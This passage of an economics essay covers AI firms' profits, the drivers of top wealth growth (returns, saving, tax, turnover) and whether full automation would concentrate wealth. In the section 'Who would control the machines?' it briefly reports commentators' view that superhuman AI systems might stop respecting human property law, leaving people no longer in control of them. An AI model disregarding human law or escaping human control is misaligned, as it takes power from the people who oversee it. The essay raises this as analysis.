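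SpaceX is one of those suppliers and also has competing AI models of its own. The company as a whole made a loss in 2025, and Tully describes its capital spending as "mushrooming". Renting computing power to Anthropic gives it income from AI even when customers prefer a rival's model, so it doesn't depend entirely on the success of the models its data centres were built for.

### Which of these profits could last?

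Investors have recently become much less confident about Nvidia's future profits. Its shares closed 48% below their October record on 20 November 2026, although its profit had doubled in a year. Phillips (2026), in *Nvidia Stock Has Crashed 48% and Now Trades at 15 Times Earnings*, puts the price at only 8.2 times the profit that analysts expect next year. In the valuation formula, this means that the discount rate exceeds growth by 12.2 percentage points. At a discount rate of 8%, investors would be expecting profit to shrink by about 4% a year for ever.

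That may overstate investors' doubts about Nvidia's market position. Its founder, Jensen Huang, had just resigned as chief executive, and regulators were reportedly examining the company's accounts. Such news leads investors to discount future profits at a higher rate, as well as to forecast lower profits. But MarketWatch's *Nvidia's stock clinches a stretch of weekly losses not seen since 2008* (2026) notes that investors had begun to question future demand for AI before he left.

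Nvidia's best protection against competitors is probably the software used to program its chips. Years of code rely on it, so customers who switch to another company's chips have to rewrite and test programs that already work. Nvidia has also agreed to buy Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and has raised its commitments to suppliers from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Those commitments may secure factory capacity that rivals would want, but will become a burden if demand drops.

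Nvidia's biggest customers have the money and the motive to design their own chips, as Google and Amazon already do. Cloud companies spent $60 billion on Nvidia's data centre products in a single quarter, and a buyer that could save half of its share of that spending can afford the design work. Large customers can reduce a supplier's profit this way even when small rivals can't. Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall three points in the next quarter, to 71% or 72%, though that doesn't establish a trend.

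The laboratories are in a weaker position because customers can compare their products and switch supplier quickly. Anyone can also download an open-weight model and run it on suitable hardware. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models in early December 2026, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. Amazon released another, Ergo, on 1 December. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* reports that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's coding test, against 85% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but cost a tenth as much.

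The value of a better model depends on the cost of its rival's mistakes. Suppose Claude passes 85% of tasks at $10 each, Ergo passes 65% at $1 each, and a programmer must spend $100 worth of time on each task the model fails. The average total is $25 with Claude and $36 with Ergo, so Claude is the better buy. Anthropic could charge up to $21 before customers left. If a failure costs only $30, the totals are $14.50 and $11.50, and Ergo is cheaper. If Ergo improves enough to pass 80% of tasks, Anthropic can charge no more than $6, even when failures cost $100.

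A laboratory therefore has to keep improving just to hold its price. Anthropic's recent experience fits this. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) links the company's slower third-quarter growth to a period when users found its models weaker than competitors' models, including OpenAI's. Its revenue still rose by nearly half in three months, so customers can switch without leaving a company entirely.

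The huge cost of computing power keeps most newcomers from competing to build the best model. But a barrier that costs its owner hundreds of billions of dollars is much less profitable than a network of users that costs almost nothing to maintain. Investors nevertheless valued Anthropic at $1.18 trillion on 20 November. At a discount rate of 8%, justifying that value would take a profit of about $35 billion a year, starting now and growing 5% annually. Anthropic's operating profit in its best quarter so far was equivalent to $3.9 billion a year.

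AI that speeds up its own development could justify such a price. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that its business depends on achieving this and that it will otherwise lose to its rivals. If a better model helps its owner build the next one sooner, a small lead could grow until nobody else could catch up, and the extra profit would stop shrinking. But if several laboratories achieve this at about the same time, and open-weight developers remain some months behind, competition could still pass most of the gain on to customers.

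The established platforms depend less on which laboratory wins. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, points out that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue flows through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also sell competing AI products. These companies already have business customers, data centres and large profits from older products. They can earn money from a successful laboratory while trying to replace it, and a customer who changes models may still pay the same cloud company.

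## Why do the largest fortunes grow faster than the economy?

Innovation and market power help explain how a fortune begins. Whether top wealth shares then rise depends on how fast the largest fortunes grow compared with the wealth of the whole country. With everything as a yearly percentage, and tax and spending measured against the fortune:

$$\text{growth of a fortune's share} \approx \text{rate of return} - \text{tax} - \text{spending} - \text{growth of total wealth}$$

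Suppose a fortune grows by 7% a year after tax and spending, while total wealth grows by 3%. Its share of the total then grows by about 3.9% a year (1.07/1.03 ≈ 1.039). The share doubles in about 18 years and is nearly seven times as large after 50.

The real figures are close to this example. The 400 richest Americans owned 0.9% of household wealth in 1982 and 4.1% in 2025, according to *How Much Tax Do US Billionaires Pay?* (Balkir, Saez and colleagues, 2025). The group's share grew about 3.6% a year. But the members of the group changed, so this rate doesn't measure how fast any one fortune grew.

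### When r is greater than g

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2014), Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to concentrate when *r*, the return on capital, is higher than *g*, the growth rate of the economy. Among other conditions, this requires owners to save enough of their return. If *r* is 5% and total wealth grows by 2%, an owner's share of that wealth rises only if tax and spending take less than 3% of the fortune each year. A retired couple who live on 4% of their savings each year fall behind, while someone with $100 billion would have to spend or pay in tax more than $3 billion a year for their share to fall.

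Total wealth can also grow faster than the economy, as it has in the United States since 1982. A fortune then has to grow faster than the economy just to keep its share of total wealth.

Inheritance affects how large fortunes remain because families divide them. If a fortune grows 5% a year while the economy grows 2%, after 30 years it is 2.4 times as large relative to the economy. If three children then split it equally, each has a fortune about 20% smaller, relative to the economy, than their parent started with. An only child would inherit the full amount.

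Luck can concentrate wealth even if the rich, on average, fall behind. Gomez (2016), in *Displacement and the Rise in Top Wealth Inequality*, models fortunes that each have their own random gains and losses. If rich people's wealth grows more slowly than total wealth on average, concentration settles at a stable level. The Pareto exponent, which is lower when wealth is more concentrated, is then:

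$$\text{Pareto exponent} = 1 + \frac{2 \times \text{shortfall in growth}}{\text{volatility}^2}$$

Volatility is the standard deviation of the random part of a fortune's yearly growth, and Gomez estimates it at about 27% for the richest Americans. With a shortfall of 1.8 percentage points a year, the power law's exponent is 1 + 0.036/0.073, or about 1.5. If everyone's wealth followed that power law, the top 1% would own 22% of all wealth. If volatility were 10%, the exponent would be 4.6 and the top 1% would own less than 3%.

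So *r* above *g* is neither necessary nor sufficient for wealth to concentrate. If the wealth of the rich grows faster than total wealth on average, their share has no stable level in the model and keeps rising until something changes.

### Do richer people earn higher returns?

Piketty also suggested that the rich may earn a higher *r* than everyone else. Testing this requires records of both wealth and income, which Norway has because it taxes wealth. In *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth*, Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues (2020) used tax records for the whole country from 2005 to 2015 and found that people at the 90th percentile of net worth earned annual returns 18 percentage points higher than people at the 10th, or 10 points higher after tax.

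Much of the 18-point gap in returns comes from debt at the bottom. Fagereng and colleagues subtract interest payments from a person's investment income and divide the result by the value of the person's assets. Someone with $20,000 in the bank at 1% and $60,000 of loans at 5% receives $200, pays $3,000 and has a return of −14%. For financial assets alone, the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles was 1.6 points. The 18-point gap therefore better explains why people in debt fall behind than why billionaires pull ahead.

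Bach, Calvet and Sodini (2020), in *Rich Pickings?*, looked more closely at the very top, using the balance sheets of all Swedish households from 2000 to 2007. Because a few years of actual returns are a noisy guide to the long run, they estimated the return each household could expect from the risks in its portfolio. Households in the broad middle of the wealth distribution could expect to earn 4.5 to 5 percentage points a year more than a riskless investment, while the top 0.01% could expect 8.3 points more. A lead of nearly four points, kept up for 30 years, would roughly triple a fortune relative to one in the middle.

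The two teams disagree about the reason. Bach and colleagues found no sign that rich Swedes pick better investments. They attribute the higher returns to holding so many shares and private businesses, which earn more on average because they carry a risk of large losses. Fagereng and colleagues agree that risk matters but think that skill and financial knowledge matter too. Norwegians who were richer in 2004 earned higher returns over the next 11 years, even after adjusting for how much those returns fluctuated. Some people also earned persistently higher interest than others on insured bank deposits, where the extra return can't be a reward for risk.

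Differences in method probably explain part of the disagreement. The Norwegian study measures the return on a private business by dividing its profit by its tax value, which is often too low, so successful owners can look more skilful than they are. The Swedish study uses a model to estimate the return investors should expect for the risk they take. In the years it covers, the actual return of the top 1% was only about one percentage point a year higher than that of households just below the middle.

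Being rich may itself raise a person's investment returns. To test this, Bach and colleagues compared Swedish twins, who share a family background but often differ greatly in wealth. When one twin is in the richest 0.5%, the other is outside it 84% of the time. A twin in the top 0.01% had an expected annual return 3.6 percentage points higher than a twin of middling wealth, nearly the same gap as between unrelated people. This is good evidence that wealth leads people to take more risk, perhaps because a person with $50 million can lose half of it and still live well. It isn't conclusive, since the richer twin may have been bolder from the start.

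These differences are large enough to increase inequality on their own. The Swedish team calculated in a VoxEU article that the top 0.01%'s share of wealth would grow by 4.5% a year if households reinvested their returns.

### Putting everything into one company

A higher average return is only one effect of risk. Rich Swedes also take a lot of risk that investors could avoid by spreading their money. For the top 0.01%, the volatility specific to their holdings is 27.5% a year, compared with about 6% for households just inside the richest fifth.

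Suppose 1,000 founders each keep all their wealth in one company. Every company has an expected return of 8% a year and a volatility of 40%, and their fortunes are independent of each other. (The sums below assume lognormal returns, the usual textbook choice.) After 20 years:

- The founders as a group can expect to have 4.7 times what they started with.
- The founder in the middle has slightly less than at the start.
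- The luckiest one in a thousand has over 230 times as much, a return of about 31% a year.

If the same 1,000 people had each owned a small piece of every company, nearly all of them would have ended up with about 4.7 times their money, and none would be near the top of a rich list. The people at the top are therefore mostly those who did not diversify and were either right or lucky.

Anyone who judged the strategy by its luckiest founder would expect 31% a year instead of 8%. The same selection effect inflates the 19.3% that UBS reports for "moonshot" billionaires.

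Gomez estimates that the fortunes of the Forbes 400 fluctuate about as much as if each household had split its money equally among only five unrelated firms. Atkeson and Irie found in *Understanding 100 Years of the Evolution of Top Wealth Shares* that a simple model of family firms with volatile values closely reproduces the path of American top wealth shares over the past century.

Swings in the stock market as a whole also affect large fortunes, and diversification can't remove them. Gomez (2024), in *Wealth Inequality and Asset Prices*, attributes large and lasting movements in top wealth shares to the rich holding more of their wealth in stocks than other people do.

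### Old money and new money

The names at the top of the wealth rankings change often, as they should if many of the largest fortunes come from bets on a single company. Fewer than 10% of the households on the Forbes 400 list in 1983 were still on it in 2017.

Turnover can raise the top share even when the people already at the top are losing money. Suppose the two richest people in a country have $10 billion and $6 billion, and the third richest has $5 billion. A year later, the first two have $9 billion and $5 billion, and the third has $12 billion. The original top two have lost $2 billion between them, but the new top two have $21 billion, up from $16 billion. If the country's total wealth hasn't changed, the top two's share of it has risen by 31%.

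Gomez used Forbes' lists to separate how fast existing fortunes grew relative to the country's wealth from the effect of people entering and leaving the top group. The table shows both, in percentage points a year. The last column covers deaths, inheritance and population growth.

| Top group | Growth of its wealth share | Existing fortunes | Entry and exit | Deaths and population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
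| United States, 1983–2017 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 2.3 | −0.3 |
| United States, 2010–2017 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 1.4 | −1.4 |
| China, 2010–2017 | 1.0 | −2.5 | 4.2 | −0.8 |
| Russia, 2010–2017 | 8.0 | 6.9 | 1.1 | 0.0 |

The first row comes from Gomez's working paper, which treats population growth differently, so the rows aren't exactly comparable. The published version, *Decomposing the Growth of Top Wealth Shares* (Gomez 2023), also attributes about half of the recent American rise to entry and exit. The other three rows come from the published paper's supplement. The figures for existing fortunes in China and Russia are imprecise because they cover about 50 billionaires in each country over a few years.

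The American figures are evidence against the idea that top shares rose simply because the same rich people got richer, though that idea fits recent years better. The contribution of newcomers fell from 3.0 points a year in 1983–1993 to 1.4 points in 2005–2016, partly because company values fluctuated less and partly because the fortunes already at the top were so large that few people could overtake them.

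Gomez concludes that the rise in inequality in the 1980s and 1990s was "far from being a symptom of a stalling economy" and reflected rapid innovation, which directly contradicts the failure argument. He finds that people who enter the top group own firms with about twice as many new patents as the firms of people already there, and three times as many citations to those patents, even within the same industry and year. This evidence suggests that many newcomers were innovators, but it can't show how much of their wealth was a reward for innovation, since patents also keep rivals out. Newcomers also matter less now than they did in the 1980s and 1990s.

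In *Why Are the Wealthiest So Wealthy?*, Hubmer, Halvorsen and colleagues (2026) traced rich Norwegians back through up to 26 years of tax records to see how they became so wealthy. The richest 0.1% of those aged 50 to 54 had about $54 million on average, so most were far from billionaires. The researchers ranked this group by their wealth in their twenties plus later inheritances, and called the top quarter Old Money and the bottom quarter New Money. They then replaced one factor at a time with its value for households of middling wealth, to see how much of the wealth gap each factor explained.

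| Cause of the gap | All of the top 0.1% | New Money | Old Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher saving rates | 39% | 50% | 31% |
| Inheritance | 33% | −1% | 42% |
| Higher returns | 25% | 38% | 26% |
| Higher pay | 3% | 13% | 1% |

New Money started with about $1.47 of debt for every dollar of assets. It earned 12.2% a year on its net wealth, against 7.5% for Old Money. Over 26 years, with everything reinvested, $1 grows to about $20 at New Money's rate and $6.50 at Old Money's.

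Saving comes first in the table, and Blanchet (2023), in *Uncovering the Dynamics of the Wealth Distribution*, also ranks higher saving by the wealthiest first among the causes of the rise in the American top 1% wealth share since the 1980s. Hubmer and colleagues count gains in the value of a business as income, so an owner who doesn't sell is counted as saving the gain, whether or not they are thrifty. If an owner's company gains $100 million in value, and the owner earns a salary of $1 million and spends $2 million, the saving rate is 98%. The wealthiest also save a lot partly because they have more income than anyone can easily spend.

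Looking back only at people who ended up rich leaves out everyone who tried and failed, so Hubmer and colleagues also followed people forward from their starting wealth. Those who started rich still saved more and earned higher returns than others, so leaving out the people who failed can't explain the whole pattern.

### Shares the public can't buy

Many of the highest returns come before a company lists on a stock exchange. Until then, its shares belong mostly to founders, staff, professional funds and rich individuals. SpaceX was already worth $1.77 trillion when the public could first buy its shares on an exchange. Early investors could make a hundred times their money. For buyers at the listing to do the same, SpaceX would have to be worth $177 trillion, about one and a half times the world's annual economic output.

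Innovation at private firms may matter more than it used to. *Private Innovation and Wealth Inequality* estimates that corporate innovation, after research costs, has added about 2% a year to household wealth since 1975, and that a growing share of the value comes from private firms. The estimate is rough. Private firms have no share price, so the researchers valued their patents based on how the share prices of listed firms react to similar new patents.

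Being able to invest in private companies doesn't guarantee good returns. In Norway, private businesses returned an average of 10.4% a year after inflation, but the median return was only 0.5%, because a few very successful firms pulled the average up. Bach and colleagues found that Swedish owners of private companies earned no more than would be expected for the risks they took. A small saver who bought into one private company would therefore probably do badly. A fund that owned hundreds of them would be a better way to share in the next SpaceX, although its fees could take much of the gain.

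### What billionaires pay in tax

Tax could slow the growth of the largest fortunes, but economists disagree about how much billionaires pay because they disagree about what to count. For example, a founder might own a tenth of a company that makes $10 billion in profit in one year, pays $2 billion in corporate tax and keeps the rest. The founder's shares rise in value by $5 billion that year. The founder sells a few of them, realises a gain of $80 million and pays $20 million in personal tax on it.

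| Taxes counted | Income counted | Tax rate |
|---|---|---|
| Personal tax | Taxable income of $80 million | 25% |
| Personal tax | A tenth of the profit, $1 billion | 2% |
| Personal tax and a tenth of the corporate tax | A tenth of the profit, $1 billion | 22% |
| Personal tax and a tenth of the corporate tax | Rise in wealth plus tax, $5.2 billion | 4% |

Balkir and colleagues used roughly the method in the third row. They matched the Forbes 400 to their personal and business tax returns and found that the group paid 23.8% of its income in taxes of all kinds in 2018–2020. The rate was 30% for the whole population and 45% for the highest-paid people. The richest 400 had paid about 30% in 2010–2017, before corporate tax cuts and a fall in their reported business income.

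The group's tax rate is low mainly because little of its income appears on personal tax returns. The group's private corporations paid out less than 10% of their profits as dividends. Its partnerships and similar firms made profits in their ordinary accounts but reported losses for tax purposes, thanks to rules such as generous deductions for investment. Estate tax adds little, at 0.8% of wealth for members who died while married and 7% for those who died single.

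Corporate tax makes up about 9 of the 23.8 percentage points, so it matters who bears it. Balkir and colleagues assign all of a company's tax to its owners. The Congressional Budget Office assumes that workers bear a quarter of corporate tax through lower pay and that owners of capital in general bear the rest. The Budget Office's method would make the billionaires' rate lower, so assigning all the tax to the company's owners works against the researchers' conclusion.

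Counting unrealised gains as income can lower the tax rate sharply, as the last row of the example shows. OMB, the White House budget office, helped to produce a much-quoted estimate that the 400 richest families pay 8.2%. That estimate counts only federal income tax but includes unrealised gains in income. When Balkir and colleagues counted all taxes and all gains in wealth over 2010–2019, they got 21.2%, not far below their main estimate. The same measure would give a much lower rate in a year when share prices soar, and it could be meaningless in a crash, because income would be negative.

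David Splinter, who also disputes Saez and Zucman's figures on top incomes, estimates that the top 400 pay a tax rate 13 points above the national average, instead of 6 points below it. In a comment quoted in Marginal Revolution's *David Splinter on how much tax billionaires pay* (2025), he argues that Forbes often lists a whole family's wealth under one name, so one person's tax return misses part of the tax. He also thinks the lower figure leaves out some taxes and counts some capital income twice. Suppose a company keeps $100 million of profit and its shares rise by the same amount. If the owner then sells, adding the realised gain to the profit would count the same money twice and make the tax rate look too low. The Cato Institute likewise blames the low estimates on flawed methods.

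Part of the dispute concerns everyone else's taxes. If government benefits count as negative taxes, poor households pay almost no net tax, and the system looks much more progressive. Zucman objects to this treatment in *Why do billionaires pay much less tax than the average American?* and adds that it hardly changes the middle-class tax rate. Neither side is neutral. Cato campaigns for lower taxes, and Boll, Saez and Zucman (2026) disclose in *California Billionaires* that Saez gave unpaid advice on a proposed tax on the state's billionaires.

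The comparison with the average American therefore remains unsettled, but the one with highly paid workers is less disputed. Splinter puts the tax rate at 45% for the 0.01% of Americans with the highest incomes and accepts that it may be lower for those with the most wealth.

Tax as a share of wealth matters more to the growth of fortunes than tax as a share of income. In 2018–2020 the richest 400 gave away 0.6% of their wealth a year, which was 11% of their income, so their income was about 5.5% of their wealth. A tax rate of 23.8% on that income equals 1.3% of their wealth a year. Much of this is corporate tax, which companies pay before shareholders earn any return, so the remaining taxes slow the growth of a fortune by at most 0.8 percentage points a year.

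Raising the tax rate to the 45% that top earners pay would take another 1.2% of wealth a year. If nothing else changed, the fortune that grew by 7% a year would grow by 5.8%, and its share of total wealth would double in 26 years instead of 18.

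## Would AI that replaces workers concentrate wealth further?

Besides tax, falling returns can slow the growth of a large fortune. As owners as a group build up more capital, each new machine tends to earn less than the one before, and the return on all wealth falls. In December 2025, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that AI could prevent this fall. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, they write that Thomas Piketty's theory of ever-growing inequality was wrong about the past but is probably right about the future.

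The worry that machines hurt workers is much older than AI. Krugman (2026), in *Technology, Capital and Skills*, recounts how the economist David Ricardo dismissed it before Parliament in 1819, but wrote two years later that replacing labour with machinery is "often very injurious" to workers. Krugman, by contrast, has recently become more sceptical of some extreme AI scenarios.

### Hammers, hands and robots

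Capital here means everything productive except labour, such as buildings, tools and computers. Trammell and Patel start from the view that capital and labour complement each other. A third hammer adds little for a worker with two hands, so when rich people save more and buy more hammers, the return on each hammer falls and the wages of people who can use hammers rise. Inequality that comes from accumulating capital has therefore tended to correct itself.

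A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. Most inventions save labour, which suggests that labour is the scarce input. If capital could already expand the economy without more workers, each advance in technology could permanently speed up growth, but growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady for centuries.

Trammell and Patel expect this to change with "full automation", meaning a world where capital is abundant and machines could produce every good and service, or a close substitute for it. Some people might still work, perhaps for high wages, but production wouldn't depend on them. New robots wouldn't need human operators, so robots would stay useful as their number grew, and nearly all income would go to the owners of capital.

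Income would then be about as unequal as ownership. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. The highest national figure on record for income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel think shares are a better guide to the future than wealth as a whole, because much of what poorer families own is housing, which doesn't help build or run robots.

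Trammell and Patel expect inequality to keep rising under full automation because some people save more than others, and because the rich can invest in private AI firms that most savers can't. Full automation would not by itself make wealth more concentrated. If everyone saved the same fraction of their income, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and suffered no shocks, inequality would settle at a very high level.

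Suppose two heirs start with $1 billion each and earn 10% a year. One spends 2% of the fortune each year and the other 5%, so the fortunes grow by about 8% and 5%. After 50 years the thriftier heir has four times as much as the other, and after 100 years about 17 times. In the past, such saving would eventually have lowered the 10% return, but in a fully automated economy it might not.

Newcomers would also find it harder to catch up. Today a person without wealth can save from wages or start a company, and new fortunes account for much of the rise since the 1980s in the share of American wealth held by the richest people. Under full automation, people would have little or no wage income to save, and AI systems owned by existing investors would do the work of entrepreneurs. Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up, which is putting underused labour to work with imported machines.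 Trammell and Patel conclude that a progressive worldwide tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme.

### Ten times as much capital

The argument depends on how easily firms can replace workers, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, σ is about 2. If they use only 5% more, σ is about 0.5. A standard production function gives output *Y* from capital *K* and labour *L*, with *a* setting the weight of capital:

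$$Y = \left(a\,K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-a)\,L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

If each input earns what its last unit adds to output, the function implies a simple rule for dividing income:

$$\frac{\text{capital share}}{\text{labour share}} = \frac{a}{1-a}\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}$$

More capital per worker lowers the capital share when σ is below 1, because the exponent is then negative, and raises it when σ is above 1.

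Suppose the capital share starts at 40%, so the ratio of capital's share to labor's is 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, and capital per worker then rises tenfold. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is −1 and the ratio falls to 0.067, a capital share of about 6%. If σ is 2, the exponent is 0.5 and the ratio rises to 0.67 × √10, or 2.1, a capital share of about 68%. The same function also gives the change in output, wages and the return on each unit of capital.

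| Elasticity of substitution | Output | Wage | Return per unit of capital | Total income from capital | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 1.6 | × 2.4 | × 0.02 | × 0.24 | 6% |
| 1 | × 2.5 | × 2.5 | × 0.25 | × 2.5 | 40% |
| 2 | × 3.5 | × 1.9 | × 0.59 | × 5.9 | 68% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | × 4.6 | × 1 | × 1 | × 10 | 87% |

In the first row, owners have ten times as much capital but only a quarter of the income they started with. Nobody would keep investing for so little, so the row shows how strong the old check is and is not a forecast. In practice, inventions have let each worker use more and better machines, which is how capital could grow so much without its share of income collapsing.

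Wages rise in the first three rows and stay level in the last. More capital alone therefore doesn't make workers poorer, even where their share of income shrinks. A new technology can make them poorer, because it changes the function by giving machines some tasks that people used to do.

### Would the capital share reach 100%?

The economist Brian Albrecht thinks Trammell and Patel move too quickly from easy substitution to an economy in which workers receive nothing. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he notes that most estimates put the elasticity of substitution well below 1. This objection is weak on its own because the estimates describe machines that need people to run them, and Trammell and Patel accept the estimates for the past. Albrecht also finds it plausible that AI will make substitution much easier.

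His better argument is that an elasticity above 1 raises the capital share but doesn't necessarily take it to 100%. Owners add capital only while its return covers wear and tear plus the return savers want for waiting to spend their money. Suppose capital earns 12% a year before wear and tear, 5% of it wears out each year, and savers want 3% after that. In the example with an elasticity of 2, the return before wear and tear falls to 8% once capital has grown about fivefold. Owners then stop adding capital, and its share of income stays at 60%.

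Albrecht calls a labour share of zero a "knife-edge" outcome, which seems too strong. With an elasticity of 2, the return in this example can never fall below 4.8%, however much capital there is. If AI doubled what every machine could do, that floor would rise to 9.6%. Since this is above the 8% that owners need, capital would grow forever and the labour share would shrink towards zero.

But rapid progress also makes equipment obsolete. Albrecht considers it plausible that cutting-edge AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year. If all capital lost value that fast, owners would need a return of 33%, and machines would have to become about seven times as productive to keep the floor above that. Obsolescence may be less of an obstacle than this suggests, because equipment usually becomes obsolete when better equipment is available for the same money, so a dollar spent on replacement buys more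 computing power than before. Nobody knows which effect would be larger, but the labour share could fall a long way in either case.

The disagreement matters for tax policy. Albrecht argues that a tax on capital would hurt workers during the decades when they still earn wages, because savers who want a fixed return after tax will save less. In the same example, a 50% tax on the return after wear and tear would stop capital from growing once it was about a third larger than at the start, instead of five times as large. The tax would raise 13% of the economy's original output each year but lower yearly wages by 26% of that output, so workers would lose out even if the government gave them all the revenue.

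That result requires savers to insist on exactly 3%, whatever the tax. If they accepted less, owners would bear part of the tax. Once wages had become negligible, workers would have little to lose from such a tax. It would still slow growth, as Trammell and Patel acknowledge, but they consider it worthwhile.

### Would people still pay for people?

In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology writer Ben Thompson argues that people will still want things from other people. In 1810, 81% of Americans worked in agriculture, and 200 years later about 1% did. Machines replaced nearly all farm workers, but new and better-paid work appeared. Thompson expects this to happen again, with art, company and performance becoming more valuable because a human provides them.

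The history of farming only partly supports him. Former farm workers moved into factories and offices because the machines of the time couldn't do those jobs. Full automation would leave displaced workers no other jobs to move into, except where customers care whether a person does the work.

That exception could be large. Suppose the economy grows to ten times its present size and people spend a fifth of their income on things they want only from other people. Workers would receive about 20% of income, compared with a little over half of business output in the United States now, but their total income would be almost four times what it is today. Thompson could therefore be right about living standards even if Trammell and Patel are right about how income is divided.

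Thompson's favourite example also raises a difficulty, because he and Patel both make money by podcasting, where a few performers can win most of the audience, as in Sherwin Rosen's example of recorded singers. Each nurse or teacher can serve far fewer people, so demand for human presence in those jobs would spread income much more widely than demand for podcasts.

Thompson also asks whether it would matter who owned the robots if they could give everyone everything. But even very cheap goods would cost something, because they would still require land, energy and materials, and a person with no wage and no capital couldn't buy them without help. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz makes the same point and adds that a very small tax in such a rich economy would keep everyone comfortable. Such a tax would prevent poverty but hardly reduce the concentration of wealth.

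### Who would control the machines?

Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, agrees that the conclusion follows from the premises ("This is basic math") but thinks several of them are unstated and unlikely. Trammell and Patel assume that people survive and remain the main owners of capital, that they can make sensible investment decisions in a world of far more capable machines, and that everyone keeps respecting property rights however large fortunes grow.

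Mowshowitz argues that if AI systems could own property, those that invested for the highest return would end up with nearly everything, and that if they couldn't, they would find it hard to trade and do business. Either way, he sees no good reason why systems more capable than any human should obey human property law indefinitely. Thompson also doubts that they would, and thinks people are more likely to lose control of such AI than to keep governing it under the property laws of 2025. He also expects people's idea of property to change if goods become abundant.

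Trammell and Patel set out only to explore what would follow if Piketty's model applied to an economy that runs on AI, so these objections don't refute their essay. But the objections do make the essay a poor forecast of who would own wealth in the distant future. A shareholder's claim to a robot factory depends on the courts and officials who enforce it, and a century of rapid change could alter both. The objections are much weaker over the next decade or two, because AI could greatly raise capital's share of income while people still controlled the technology and ordinary company law still applied.

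Mowshowitz also complains that Albrecht keeps asking how easily capital replaces labour, even in a scenario where it has already replaced all labour. The two are partly talking about different periods. Albrecht is mainly interested in the transition, when wages still matter, and Mowshowitz in a time when human work has no economic value.

### A larger share for capital or fewer owners

A higher capital share and more concentrated ownership both increase inequality, but in different ways. The table shows the richest 1%'s share of total income if they receive 10% of all wages and own either 35% or 50% of all capital, assuming everyone earns the same return on capital.

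| Capital owned by the richest 1% | Income share when capital gets 40% | Income share when capital gets 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 20% | 22.5% |
| 50% | 26% | 30% |

Across each row, capital brings in more income but its owners stay the same. Down each column, it brings in the same income but fewer people own it. If all income came from capital, the richest 1% would receive 35% or 50% of it, matching their share of the wealth. If everyone owned an equal part of the capital, any 1% of people would receive only 1% of the income, even with full automation. Automation therefore produces extreme inequality only when ownership is concentrated.

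Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, explain how automation could cause both changes. When machines take over tasks, firms want more capital. People supply it only if they earn a higher return, and the higher return makes existing fortunes grow faster. In the model, some owners lose everything each year, through bad luck, heavy spending or heirs who squander the money. The balance between growth and loss determines how concentrated wealth becomes:

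$$\frac{1}{\text{Pareto exponent}} = \frac{\text{yearly growth of surviving fortunes}}{\text{yearly rate of loss}}$$

If each year surviving fortunes grow by 2% and 4% of owners lose theirs, the Pareto exponent of the wealth distribution is 2. In a country where all wealth followed that distribution, the richest 1% would own 10% of it. If automation raised the growth rate to 3%, the exponent would fall to 1.33 and the richest 1% would own 32%.

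In a simple version of the model, automation raises the capital share from 34.5% to 43%, matching the rise in the United States between 1980 and 2014. The return on wealth rises from 6.5% to 7.2% and output grows by 11%, but the average wage ends up 1% lower. Workers lose because the productivity gain is small and owners' income rises by more than the whole gain. If savers supplied unlimited capital at a fixed return, as in Albrecht's benchmark, the whole gain would eventually go to workers. Under that same assumption, taxes on capital appear to hurt workers.

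In a fuller version of the model, automation raises the measure of inequality among top incomes from 0.54 to 0.65, about 75% of the increase that Piketty, Saez and Zucman estimated. Moll and colleagues find that most of this rise comes from more concentrated ownership, and that a higher capital share has a small direct effect.

The 75% is best read as an upper estimate. Moll and colleagues chose an amount of automation that would explain the whole fall in the labour share, although market power or weaker unions may have caused part of it. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) cites work that attributes much of the measured rise in the capital share to housing and higher markups. Gerald Auten and David Splinter also dispute the estimates of top incomes that the model is meant to match.

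Automation can leave some households worse off even when it raises total consumption. In one case simulated in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), automation increases the capital stock by 63% and total consumption by 18%, and also raises total wages. But low-skilled households with little wealth consume less than they would without automation, because it reduces the wages they depend on and they own too little capital to share in the profits.

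### Owning the software or the hardware

In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) expect income from AI to be even more concentrated than income from other capital. Training the best models is so expensive that only a few firms can do it, and each firm can copy its software onto new machines almost instantly. Their expectation is reasonable, but it isn't an independent measurement, because their figures on who owns wealth and shares come from Trammell and Patel.

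It may also apply only for a time. The model has three inputs: human thinking, AI software, and physical capital such as robots and computers. AI can replace human thinking, but neither can produce anything without physical capital. While AI is still spreading, the owners of the software may take a fast-growing share of income. Later, software is plentiful but there is too little hardware to run it on, so the income goes to the owners of the hardware. In the model's long run, AI software's share of income falls to zero and physical capital's share rises to 100%.

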